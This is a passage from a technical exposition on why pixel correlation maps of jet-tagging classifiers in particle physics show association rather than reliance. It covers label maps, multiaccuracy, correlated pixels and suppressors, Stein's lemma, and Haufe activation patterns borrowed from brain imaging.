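The second subjet's correlation with the output is above 0.99, and the leading subjet's is −0.03, so the leading subjet would be almost colourless on a map. Yet halving its energy would double the output, and the classifier could not compute an output without it. The leading subjet's correlation is small only because its energy hardly varies in this sample.

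### From size to importance

It is tempting to treat the strongly coloured pixels as the important ones. Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020), in *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, made this step into a definition. They studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that people do not notice but that cause a network to misclassify it. In their theory, a pixel *x*ₖ belongs to the "Region of Importance" if

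corr(*x*ₖ, ŷ) ≥ δ₁

where ŷ is the correct label and δ₁ is a threshold for what they call the pixel's leverage on the output. A second region, the "Region of Attack", uses the correlation with the wrong label that the attacker wants.

The definition would misclassify several of the pixels described so far. It doesn't take the absolute value of the coefficient, so it leaves out every pixel with a negative coefficient, including the centre of the DeepTop map. It would omit the leading subjet in the ratio example, although the output depends entirely on it. It would include a watermark that the classifier ignores if the watermark appeared mostly on images of the right class. Rarely active pixels would be unlikely to reach the threshold, because their sparsity limits their coefficients.

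Chattopadhyay and colleagues built the Region of Importance from class activation maps, which project features from a network's late layers back onto the image, and tuned the threshold. To test the region, they took the pixels outside it that were vulnerable to attack and set them all to the lowest or highest possible value. If those pixels were unimportant, accuracy should have stayed the same. It stayed at 99.9 per cent for photographs of dogs but fell from 99.0 to 85.4 per cent for photographs of cats. Either some pixels outside the region mattered, or the blank patch itself caused the errors. Because the researchers did not compute the correlations, the experiment does not test the correlation-based definition, but it does show that changing a region that looks unimportant can lower accuracy.

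### Does the top tagger rely on the third subjet?

The map shows that DeepTop's output tends to be higher for jets with more energy in the region where a top quark's third subjet usually falls. This correlation is not enough to support Kagan's statement that DeepTop "relies heavily" on the third subjet.

At least two other features could produce the same colours. The first is a broad spray of soft energy on the right, which could produce the same positive region as a compact third subjet. The alignment puts the third-brightest spot of every image on the right, in background jets as well as top jets, but at no fixed position. The spot therefore smears over the right half of the average top image, and no single pixel indicates a third subjet. The second feature is the jet's mass. Energy far from the centre raises it, and top jets are much heavier than most ordinary jets, so a network that responded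 only to mass could also have a map with a negative centre and positive surroundings.

Two tests by Kasieczka and colleagues bear on the second possibility. They gave DeepTop jets from a W′ particle with the same mass as the top quark but only two decay products, and jets from top quarks with a different mass. They concluded that the network had learned both the number of subjets and the mass scale. This is better evidence than the map because the W′ jets have a top quark's mass without its three-part decay. But the paper reports the conclusion in one sentence, without scores, so it doesn't support the word "heavily". The W′ jets also differ from top jets in ways other than lacking the third subjet, such as how the energy is divided between the other two.

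Studies of other top taggers give mixed support. In *Do graph neural networks learn traditional jet substructure?*, Mokhtar, Kansal and Duarte (2022) examined ParticleNet, a network that treats a jet as a set of particles and links each particle to its neighbours. They used layerwise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and assigns each link a share of it. They then divided every jet into exactly three subjets and measured the fraction of the most relevant links that joined particles in different subjets. After training, this fraction was higher for top jets than for ordinary jets, while ten untrained networks showed no such difference. ParticleNet therefore seems to use the division into subjets. But the fraction includes links between the leading and second subjets, so it does not isolate the role of the third subjet.

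A result in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) at first seems to contradict Kagan. Rai and Ganguly trained linear models, called probes, to predict standard jet variables from the internal values of a Particle Transformer, another network that works on particles. The probes recovered variables describing two-pronged structure better than those describing three-pronged structure. Rai and Ganguly concluded that the network had mostly reduced the task to recognising the W boson that every top quark produces when it decays.

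That does not make the third subjet irrelevant, even in their network. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W's two quarks can produce any two of the three subjets. Recognising the W therefore requires the third subjet unless the bottom quark produced it. Probes also have a limitation similar to that of correlation maps. They show that information is present inside a network, but not that the output depends on it. To test for dependence, Rai and Ganguly switched off parts of the network and found that 6 of its 16 attention heads, the units that combine information from different particles, were enough to recover 97.3 per cent of its performance score. This shows which internal parts the network needs, but not which subjets it needs.

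To justify saying that DeepTop "relies heavily" on the third subjet, someone would have to remove or weaken that subjet in a set of top jets, leave the other pixels unchanged and measure how far the output falls. Doing the same to the second subjet would give a result for comparison. A further test could spread the third subjet's energy over the surrounding pixels to find out whether the output depends on a distinct subjet or only on some energy on that side.

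## When the map describes the data instead of the classifier

The pattern in DeepTop's map may depend very little on the network. If a classifier's output equals the true probability that an image is signal, its correlation map equals the correlation map of the true labels times a constant. An analyst could then get the same pattern from the labelled images without training a network.

### The identity step by step

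Let y be the true label, 1 for signal and 0 for background, and let x_j be the intensity of pixel j. Suppose that for every image x

c(x) = E[y | x]

The right-hand side is the share of signal among all images identical to x. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, call a classifier with this output Bayes optimal. The covariance between the pixel and the label is

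Cov(x_j, y) = E[x_j y] − E[x_j] E[y]

To bring in the classifier, take the averages in two stages, first within each group of identical images and then over the groups. Within a group x_j is constant, so the average of x_j y is x_j times the group's share of signal, or x_j c(x). Averaging over the groups gives E[x_j y] = E[x_j c]. The same argument without the pixel gives E[y] = E[c]. Substituting both,

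Cov(x_j, y) = E[x_j c] − E[x_j] E[c] = Cov(x_j, c)

For a label of 0 or 1, this covariance has a simple form. Let p be the fraction of signal in the sample, and let m_S and m_B be the pixel's average intensities in signal and background images. Background images add nothing to E[x_j y], so it equals p m_S, while E[x_j] is p m_S + (1 − p) m_B. Therefore

Cov(x_j, y) = p m_S − p [p m_S + (1 − p) m_B] = p(1 − p)(m_S − m_B)

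This is the difference between the two average images at that pixel, times a constant. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariances into correlations:

r(x_j, c) = [sd(y) / sd(c)] × r(x_j, y)

The coefficients r(x_j, y) make up the label map. The factor in front of them is the same for every pixel, so the classifier affects only the overall strength of the colours.

That factor is larger when the classes are harder to separate. Replacing x_j with c in the derivation gives Var(c) = p(1 − p)(c_S − c_B), where c_S and c_B are the average outputs for signal and background. Since Var(y) = p(1 − p), the factor is 1/√(c_S − c_B). The classifier's map is 1.4 times as strong as the label map if the average outputs are 0.75 and 0.25, and about 4 times as strong if they are 0.53 and 0.47.

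### What a classifier has to satisfy

The classifier doesn't have to output the exact probability for the identity to hold. The difference between the two covariances is Cov(x_j, c − y), so they agree whenever the error c − y is uncorrelated with every pixel. Fairness researchers in computer science call nearly the same condition multiaccuracy. It requires that, for each feature in a chosen list, the average of the feature times the error be within some tolerance of zero. If the list contains all the pixels and a constant, a classifier that meets this condition with zero tolerance satisfies the identity.

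Ordinary calibration is a different condition and is not enough. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the images with an output of 0.8 are signal. Suppose two independent pixels both carry information about the class, but a classifier uses only one and outputs the share of signal among images with the same intensity in that pixel. This classifier is calibrated, but its output has no correlation with the other pixel, even though the label map would colour that pixel.

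Logistic regression meets the condition exactly on its training sample. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds an intercept and converts the total to a probability with a sigmoid. Training looks for the weights that minimise the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, derive the rate at which the average loss changes with the weight of pixel j:

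∂L/∂w_j = E[(c − y) x_j]

At the minimum, E[(c − y)x] = 0 for every pixel x. The intercept acts as the weight of a feature that always equals 1, so its equation is E[c − y] = 0. Together, these equations make the covariance between the error c − y and each pixel zero. The argument requires an intercept and no penalty on the size of the weights. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) notes that minimising the squared loss of a linear model gives the same result.

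The equations hold only approximately on new images. The number of images needed to keep the error covariance within a given tolerance grows as the inverse square of that tolerance, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many images.

### Three classifiers with the same pattern

Suppose an image has three pixels, A, B and C, each either lit (1) or dark (0), and all eight combinations are equally common. An image has a 90 per cent chance of being signal if A and C are both lit, or if B and C are both dark. All other images have a 10 per cent chance of being signal.

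An exact classifier returns 0.9 or 0.1 according to this rule. Logistic regression cannot switch between A and B based on C, so its best weights are 2.2 for A, −2.2 for B and 0 for C. It returns 0.9 if A is lit and B is dark, 0.1 if A is dark and B is lit, and 0.5 if A and B are equal. A third classifier reverses the rule. It checks whether B is dark when C is lit and whether A is lit when C is dark, and returns 0.9 if so and 0.1 if not.

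| | Images classified correctly | Standard deviation | r for A | r for B | r for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Exact classifier | 90% | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 0.28 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Backwards classifier | 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

(The figure for logistic regression counts an output of 0.5 as a coin toss.)

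All four maps are red at A, blue at B and blank at C. In every row the covariance with A is 0.10 and the covariance with B is −0.10, so the maps differ only because the outputs have different spreads. Logistic regression's map has the strongest colours because its outputs vary least, even though it classifies worse than the exact classifier.

The backwards classifier is no better than a coin toss, yet its map is identical to that of the best possible classifier. Casacuberta and colleagues prove more generally that a multiaccurate classifier's output can be completely uninformative about the label even when one feature has a correlation of 1/2 with the label. (They scale features to lie between −1 and 1, code the label as −1 or 1, and define the correlation as the average product of feature and label.) This can't happen if a feature has a correlation α greater than 1/2, because splitting the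 outputs at 0.5 then gives a classifier whose correlation with the label is at least 2α − 1.

### Do deep networks meet the condition?

Deep networks have no similar guarantee. The last layer of many networks is a logistic regression on the units before it, so in a fully trained network without penalties the errors are uncorrelated with those units, but they may still be correlated with the pixels.

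An analyst can impose the condition afterwards by fitting a linear combination of the pixels and adding it to the network's log-odds. The proof in *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) covers this case because the original log-odds are a fixed offset and drop out of the derivative. After an unpenalised fit, the corrected network's map has the same pattern as the label map on the fitting sample, whatever the original network did.

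The same derivative gives a reason to expect approximate agreement without any correction. E[(c − y) x_j] is the rate at which the logistic loss changes when we add a small multiple of pixel j to the log-odds. If it is far from zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, and training a flexible network on enough data should already have made it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) supports part of this argument. It proves that, for all but a few network sizes, minimising the squared loss gives a network that is calibrated on every large enough group that a smaller network could identify. It leaves open whether ordinary training finds such a network.

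### The published maps of W and top taggers

The agreement between DeepTop's map and the average images is weak evidence about how DeepTop works, although Kasieczka and colleagues took it as a sign that they understood the network. Their map used equal numbers of both classes, so for a classifier that satisfies the identity, each covariance is a quarter of the difference between the averages. The label map matches that difference by arithmetic, and a logistic regression trained on the same jets would match it too. A clear disagreement would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the identity failed.

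The similar maps of the two W taggers raise the same problem. The networks may have learned the same physics, or they may be quite different and have similar maps only because both maps are close to the label map. The blank centre does not show which explanation is right, because the energetic leading subjet in both kinds of jet would explain a blank centre in the label map equally well.

Neither team established that its networks met the condition, so the identity may explain these maps, but this has not been shown. Kasieczka and colleagues trained DeepTop with the squared error and remarked that this choice does not optimise "the probabilistic information". That does not settle whether DeepTop met the condition, because the exact probability also minimises the expected squared error. But when a sigmoid or an equivalent function produces the output, the squared error gives different fitting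 equations, in which each image's error is multiplied by an extra factor of c(1 − c). Errors on confidently classified images then have little effect, and the simple argument for logistic regression no longer applies.

There is some evidence that the W taggers' outputs were not exact probabilities. In de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, combining a network's output with the jet's mass improved the separation. An exact probability would already include everything the image shows about the class, so the mass could help only by restoring detail lost when the jet was converted to an image, and little was lost. They also warned that the outputs did not necessarily rise with the ratio of signal to background, as an exact probability would. But they reported that this ratio was 1 where MaxOut's output was near 0.5, which matches the exact probability when the classes have equal total weight. Even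 errors related to the mass could have been uncorrelated with each individual pixel.

Later work on top taggers did examine calibration. *Deep-Learning Jets with Uncertainties and More* (2019) describes reliability diagrams, which group jets by output and compare each group's output with its actual share of signal. One of its networks was well calibrated after a correction to the outputs. But a reliability diagram tests only ordinary calibration. To test the identity directly, one can compute the label map from the same jets and compare it with the network's map.

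### Maps made without a network

The 2021 study of hadronic resonances compared label maps with network maps. For a particle that decays to gluons versus one that decays to quarks, the label map had two orange circles at the gluon jets and two blue regions at the quark jets. For two particles that both decay to gluons, the differences were subtler but still visible.

According to the caption, the network's maps have the same pattern as the label maps but much stronger correlations. The identity predicts this, although the study did not test the condition on the errors. The researchers used the label maps to look for ideas for new classifiers. They suggested, for instance, that variables measuring energy in concentric rings should work well where the rings separate orange regions from blue ones.

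*Deep learning jet modifications in heavy-ion collisions* used a map of this kind before examining its network. The target was the ratio of a jet's transverse momentum after crossing hot nuclear matter to the transverse momentum it would have had without the matter. The derivation of Cov(x_j, y) = Cov(x_j, c) also works for a continuous target if the network returns the target's average value for each image, although the formula with class averages needs a 0/1 label.

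Pixels at the hard subjets correlated positively with the ratio because jets that lost little energy kept most of their energy there. The correlation was negative where soft particles appeared at wide angles, because lost energy tends to go there. The team took these correlations, and similar ones for standard jet variables, as a hint that a network could estimate the energy loss from the image.

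The hint was right, but the map was a poor guide to how much each part of the image mattered. When the team applied grooming, which removes soft radiation at wide angles, the map kept much of its pattern, but the network's validation loss rose from 0.0029 to 0.0065. Removing all particles below 2 GeV instead of grooming raised the loss to 0.0066. The soft particles therefore held a good deal of information that the pixel-by-pixel correlations did not show.

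### Mapping the errors

Subtracting the label's covariances from the classifier's leaves the part that the data alone cannot explain:

Cov(x_j, c) − Cov(x_j, y) = Cov(x_j, c − y)

An image of these values is an error map, which is zero everywhere if the classifier satisfies the identity. A positive value means that images with more energy in the pixel tend to get outputs that are too high relative to the other images, and a negative value means that their outputs tend to be too low. The output must be a probability, because log-odds are on a different scale from the label. Dividing each value by sd(x_j) sd(y) puts all pixels on the same scale as the label map.

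An error map still shows association, not reliance. For the calibrated classifier that looked at only one of two informative pixels, the error map is zero at the pixel it uses and −Cov(x_j, y) at the pixel it ignores. The backwards classifier has a blank error map, so a blank map doesn't prove that a classifier is good.

Several common faults do produce colours. If training stops too early, the derivatives may still be far from zero. Overfitting can also leave errors. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) explains that older image classifiers fitted small training sets so closely that a low training loss did not mean a low loss on new images. An analyst should therefore compute the error map from images outside the training set. On memorised images, c almost equals y, and that alone makes the map blank.

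Overconfidence produces a recognisable pattern in the error map. Suppose a classifier satisfies the identity, and we then move every output to k times its original distance from the signal fraction p. Each value in the error map becomes (k − 1) Cov(x_j, y), so when k is above 1, the error map has the same signs as the label map. The correlation map does not change.

Regularisation, which discourages large weights, also leaves errors. Gopalan and colleagues show that a penalty of α times the sum of the absolute weights allows an average product of error and pixel of up to α in size. For logistic regression with a squared penalty, (λ/2) Σ w_j², and an unpenalised intercept, setting the derivative to zero gives

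Cov(x_j, c − y) = −λ w_j

On the training sample, the error map then shows the model's weights with the signs reversed. It reveals what the model does with each pixel, which the correlation map does not. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but the W taggers' convolutional network used a squared penalty in its convolutional layers, so its errors may have correlated with some pixels.

A classifier can also satisfy the identity on one set of images and violate it on another. *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging* (2022) reports that a tagger trained on jets from the simulation program Pythia was poorly calibrated on jets from another program, Sherpa, with scores higher than the actual share of quark jets. An error map could show whether such errors concentrate in particular parts of the image, but it would not show an excess that is the same for every jet, because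 adding a constant does not change a covariance.

Changing the mix of classes is enough to cause a large discrepancy. An example is a classifier that uses only the earlier pixel, which is lit in 30 per cent of signal images and 10 per cent of background images. Trained on an even mix, the classifier returns 0.75 when the pixel is lit and 0.44 when it is dark. On that mix, the pixel's covariance with the output and its covariance with the label are both 0.05. If the same classifier is applied to a set in which only one image in 100 is signal, the pixel's covariance with the label falls to 0.002, but its covariance with the output is still 0.029, more than 14 times as large.

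## Pixels that are correlated with each other

A classifier can satisfy the identity and still have a map whose strongest colours fall on pixels it never uses. This happens because a pixel that tends to brighten along with one the classifier uses also correlates with the output. Jet images contain many pairs of pixels that brighten together, because the particles of a subjet often land in adjacent cells and alignment blurs neighbouring pixels together.

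### Credit inherited from other pixels

For a linear classifier, it is possible to calculate exactly how much of a pixel's covariance comes from other pixels. Let the output be

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where w_k is the weight of pixel k, d is the number of pixels and b is a constant. The covariance of pixel j with a sum equals the sum of its covariances with the separate terms, and the constant adds nothing. Therefore

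Cov(x_j, c) = w_j Var(x_j) + Σ_{k≠j} w_k Cov(x_j, x_k)

The term w_j Var(x_j) comes from the pixel's own weight. Everything else is credit that the pixel inherits from the pixels it correlates with. If K is the table of covariances between all pairs of pixels, the same equation for the whole image is

Cov(x, c) = K w

When no two pixels are correlated, the map has no inherited part, so its signs match the signs of the weights. Otherwise, the inherited part can outweigh or cancel a pixel's own part.

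In the simplest case, the classifier returns the brightness of a single pixel k. The map then shows how strongly each pixel correlates with k. If the correlation is 0.6 for the pixels next to k and 0.3 for those one step further out, the map shows a red patch five pixels wide, although the classifier uses only the middle pixel. The width of a coloured patch therefore does not show how many of its pixels the classifier uses.

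Inherited credit can also be negative. Suppose the energy at the centre of a jet and the energy everywhere else always add up to 400 GeV, and a classifier returns the energy outside the centre. The centre's correlation with the output is −1, even though the classifier never uses it. The total was roughly fixed for DeepTop's jets, so a network that used only the outer pixels could have a map with a blue centre like DeepTop's, even though adding energy to the central pixel alone would not change the network's output.

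### An unused pixel and an indispensable one

A worked example with three pixels shows how far a map can depart from reliance. The label z is +1 for signal and −1 for background, and the two classes are equally common. The noise n follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Intensities are measured relative to each pixel's average, so they can be negative:

- x₁ = z + n
- x₂ = n
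- x₃ = z + e, where e is separate normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5

The classifier returns c = x₁ − x₂, which does not use x₃, and labels an image as signal if c is positive. The noise cancels, so c = z and the classifier is always right.

The variance of x₁ is 1 + 4 = 5, and that of x₂ is 4. The covariance of x₁ with x₂ is 4, because they share the noise, and its covariance with x₃ is 1, because they share the label. x₂ and x₃ have nothing in common. With weights of 1, −1 and 0, the formula gives

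Cov(x₁, c) = 5 − 4 = 1

Cov(x₂, c) = 4 − 4 = 0

Cov(x₃, c) = 1 − 0 = 1

The pixels have standard deviations of 2.24, 2 and 1.12, and the output has a standard deviation of 1, so their correlations with the output are 0.45, 0 and 0.89. The unused pixel has the strongest colour on the map, entirely because it is correlated with x₁. The map is blank at x₂ because the pixel's own contribution of −4 cancels the +4 that comes from its correlation with x₁.

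Changing the pixels gives the opposite ranking. Setting x₃ to zero in every image has no effect. Setting x₂ to zero instead changes the output to z + n and lowers accuracy from 100 to 69 per cent. x₂ is a suppressor, like the patient's age in the earlier blood pressure example. It is unrelated to the label, but the classifier needs it to remove the noise from x₁.

Other classifiers for the same images have these maps:

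| Output | Accuracy | r for x₁ | r for x₂ | r for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | – | 0.45 | 0 | 0.89 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 100% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.89 |
| x₃ | 98% | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| x₁ | 69% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The classifiers x₁ − x₂ and x₃ have no pixels in common, but an analyst could easily mistake one's map for the other's. The map of x₁ − x₂ is also identical to the label map, so its error map is blank and the analyst can't use it to catch the mistake.

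The column for x₂ is the most misleading. This pixel is blank on the map of the classifier that needs it, but deep red on the map of the classifier that returns x₁ alone, even though that classifier ignores x₂ and x₂ carries no information about the class. The colour appears because x₁ still contains the noise n, which x₂ records. A strong colour at a pixel that is blank on the label map can therefore indicate noise that the classifier has not removed.

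### Nonlinear classifiers and Stein's lemma

A deep network has no fixed weights to put into the formula. For images whose pixels follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, Stein's lemma supplies a replacement, the average gradient:

Cov(x, c) = K E[∇c(x)]

The lemma uses the average of the gradient ∇c(x) over all images, while a gradient saliency map shows the gradient for a single image. For a linear classifier, the gradient equals w everywhere, so the lemma reduces to the earlier formula.

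The proof for one pixel takes a single line. Let φ be the density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its slope is φ′(x) = −x φ(x), so integration by parts gives

E[x c(x)] = ∫ x c(x) φ(x) dx = −∫ c(x) φ′(x) dx = ∫ c′(x) φ(x) dx = E[c′(x)]

The left-hand side is the covariance, because x has mean 0. For a whole image, we can write x = μ + A u, where μ is the average image, the entries of u are independent standard normal variables, and A is a matrix with A Aᵀ = K. The one-pixel result applies to each entry of u, and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to u is Aᵀ∇c. Therefore, Cov(x, c) = A Cov(u, c) = A Aᵀ E[∇c] = K E[∇c].

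*Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (2017) states the conditions. The inputs must be jointly Gaussian, and the function must have a slope almost everywhere, with a finite average size. The function can have kinks, as the W taggers' rectified linear units do, since they return zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. But it must not jump, because the average slope misses the change in output at a jump. For example, a classifier that returns 1 when a pixel is above its average and 0 when it is below has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, yet its output correlates with the pixel.

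*Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) uses the lemma to estimate gradients from random samples, and stresses that the result is the average gradient, not the gradient at any particular point. A pixel that raises a classifier's output in some images and lowers it in others can therefore have an average gradient of zero.

Jet images are far from Gaussian. De Oliveira and colleagues found that only 5 to 10 per cent of pixels were active, so the distribution of a typical pixel's values has a tall spike at zero and a long positive tail. A normal distribution is symmetric about its mean. Kagan adds that jet images have several small regions of high intensity instead of the smooth structures of natural photographs.

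The lemma can fail badly for such pixels. Suppose a pixel is empty in 90 per cent of images and holds 10 GeV in the rest. The output is 0.2 when the pixel is empty and 0.8 when it holds 10 GeV, and it rises only between 2 and 8 GeV. The gradient is zero for every image in the sample, so the lemma would predict a covariance of zero. The actual covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the correlation is 1. A confident network may behave like this, because a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends.

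Inherited credit does not depend on the Gaussian assumption, however. Suppose an analyst fits the output with the best linear combination of pixels, whose coefficients are β. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every pixel, so

Cov(x, c) = K β

This holds for any classifier and any images, provided the variances are finite. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) sets out both relations, though it studies activations inside neural networks instead of pixels. For Gaussian inputs, β equals the average gradient. For other inputs the two can differ, and the paper calls the resulting gap between the covariance and the lemma's prediction the "Stein residual". The map for jet images therefore still mixes each pixel's coefficient with those of its correlated neighbours, but the coefficients describe a linear approximation to the network and may not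 match its average response to small changes.

### From weights to activation patterns

Brain researchers met the same problem when they used the weights of linear classifiers to find which parts of the brain were involved in a task. The inputs were channels, such as electrodes on the scalp or small volumes in a magnetic resonance scan. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a channel can have a large weight without carrying the signal of interest, although a large weight was commonly taken as evidence that it did. Their simplest case is the pair x₁ and x₂ from the three-pixel example, with a heartbeat as the noise in both channels.

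In their next example, the noise in the two channels cancels less completely. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise is negatively correlated between the channels, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. In their simulated data, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. Yet the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels much of the noise. The sum x₁ + 2x₂ has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. For normal noise with these variances, the error rate falls from about 7 per cent with channel 1 alone to about 1 per cent with the sum.

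To recover where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model, such as a classifier, computes an output from the channels. A forward model goes the other way and describes each channel as a multiple of the output plus a remainder:

x_j = a_j c + ε_j

Here x_j and c are deviations from their averages. The numbers a_j make up the activation pattern, and the remainder ε_j must be uncorrelated with c. Taking the covariance of both sides with c removes the remainder and leaves Cov(x_j, c) = a_j Var(c). For a linear classifier, therefore,

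a = K w / Var(c)

Haufe and colleagues prove that this is the only pattern that meets the condition. A pattern entry a_j is how much higher channel j tends to be when the output is one unit higher, whereas a weight is the effect on the output of changing one channel alone. In the two-channel example, the weights 1 and 2 become a pattern proportional to 1 and 0.

A correlation map is this pattern on a different scale. Since r_j = Cov(x_j, c) / (sd(x_j) sd(c)),

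r_j = a_j sd(c) / sd(x_j)

Because sd(c) is the same for every pixel, only dividing by each pixel's standard deviation changes the picture. In the three-pixel example, dividing the pattern values 1, 0 and 1 by the standard deviations 2.24, 2 and 1.12 gives the map values 0.45, 0 and 0.89.

The Fisher-jet is a picture of weights, so it belongs to a backward model. In an even mix of the two classes, its activation pattern is proportional to μ_W − μ_L, the difference between the average W jet and the average ordinary jet, because multiplying by K cancels the matrix inverse in Fisher's formula. The Fisher-jet and a correlation map can therefore conflict at the same pixel even when both describe the same linear classifier.

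Dividing by the standard deviation has a cost. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets on a grid of 8 by 8 channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right. They then measured how closely several maps matched the true signal pattern:

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty used in training |
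| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns, and covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The signal was as strong in the upper left corner as in the lower left, but the correlation map lost most of it in the upper left because the distractor inflated the standard deviation there. A pale region on a correlation map may therefore contain a strong signal and even stronger noise.

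Covariance has the opposite weakness. Haufe and colleagues describe recordings in which artefacts are much larger than the brain signal and correlate slightly with the target. The artefacts then dominate a covariance map, so a correlation map is the better choice. Jet images also mix bright and faint pixels, so a covariance map would mostly show the bright ones around the subjets. The same calculation gives both maps, so an analyst can show them side by side.

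It is less certain how often weights mislead in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples of Haufe and colleagues were specific cases with weak signals. They added artificial signals of varying strength to real recordings from 38 electrodes inside a patient's skull and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without any added signal received weight in some cases, but they rarely ranked among the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and spread over many electrodes. They concluded that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it is not straightforward to tell whether they can be for a given data set. They did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which produce suppressors.

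### Activation patterns in brain imaging today

Brain-imaging researchers still routinely use the transformation, often calling it the "Haufe transformation". In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 28 people who were choosing between familiar pictures with known rewards and new ones. They trained logistic regressions to tell exploratory choices from safe ones at each moment, then multiplied the weights by the covariance of the brain data. They did this because a classifier can give weight to places with no relevant signal just to cancel correlated noise.

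They then took absolute values, because the sign of a pattern can depend on arbitrary factors such as which choice counts as the positive class. The resulting maps show the strength of an association but not its direction, so a reader needs another analysis to learn whether a region was more or less active during exploration. The team also ran separate regressions for each location, but they took absolute values there too.

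The transformation also works for models without a convenient list of weights. In *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) used kernel ridge regression, which makes predictions by comparing each person with the people in the training data. Their model used the connections between 400 brain regions to predict whether participants identified as African American or white American. It was right 85 per cent of the time when tested on pairs of young adults, one from each group, matched on age, sex and head motion. The team then applied Haufe's transformation to see which connections varied with the prediction. For a single predicted score, this means taking the covariance of each connection with the score, as a physicist would for the pixels of a jet.

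Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on a separate sample of people aged 6 to 21. They averaged each map over the connections of each region, and the two averaged maps correlated at 0.73. This shows that the associations are stable across samples, but not that the two models relied on the same connections, because models that use different inputs can have nearly the same pattern, as x₁ − x₂ and x₃ did.

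Haufe and colleagues warn that when two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight channels that belong to the other. Data analysis alone cannot distinguish a natural link between the processes from one created by the experiment's design.

### The dispute over suppressors

Researchers disagree about whether the blank at x₂ is a fault. Haufe and his co-authors consider it a merit. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) propose in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that standard, any colour at x₂ would be an error. They proved that the activation pattern of the best possible classifier for two features with correlated noise is exactly zero at the suppressor, whereas most other methods they studied gave it some importance.

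The argument is strongest when someone will act on the map. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss the tissue that is related to it. Similarly, a physicist who wants to know where W jets differ from ordinary jets would learn nothing from a highlighted pixel that records only noise.

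But the map is guaranteed to be blank at x₂ only if the classifier removes the noise. For the classifier that returned x₁ alone, the correlation at x₂ was 0.89, which violates Wilming and colleagues' condition. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that noise left in a classifier's output will make noise-related channels appear in its pattern, and they suggest checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. The label map avoids this problem because a pixel that is independent of the label always has zero correlation with it.

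There is also a case for crediting pixels that the classifier does not use. In *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) define a feature's importance by how much the average output varies with that feature. For a linear classifier with Gaussian inputs, each pixel's importance is its value in the correlation map times the output's standard deviation. They want correlated features to share credit because training can choose between them almost arbitrarily. If two pixels are nearly identical, a method that favours few non-zero weights may keep either one, and a map of the weights would then credit only the pixel it happened to keep.

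In one test, Zien and colleagues planted the sequence GATTACA in artificial DNA, usually with one letter changed, and trained a classifier to detect it. Because the exact sequence was rare, the classifier relied mainly on shorter fragments, and its weights for the full sequence were erratic. Their measure gave the full sequence a clearly higher importance than random sequences because it correlates with the fragments. In this case, the importance gained through correlation correctly reflected the data.

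*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) takes the opposite view. In its example, an algorithm has two inputs that are always equal and returns the value of input 1, so input 2 is irrelevant to the algorithm. Shapley values that preserve the correlation still split the credit equally between the two inputs, while values that break the correlation give all of it to input 1. A correlation map would do worse than split the credit, because both inputs would have the maximum correlation of 1.

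Janzing and colleagues argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. They conclude that to measure an input's influence, one should set it to a chosen value and draw the other inputs from their usual joint distribution, without adjusting them to match that value. By this standard, the blank at x₂ and the colour at x₃ are both failures.

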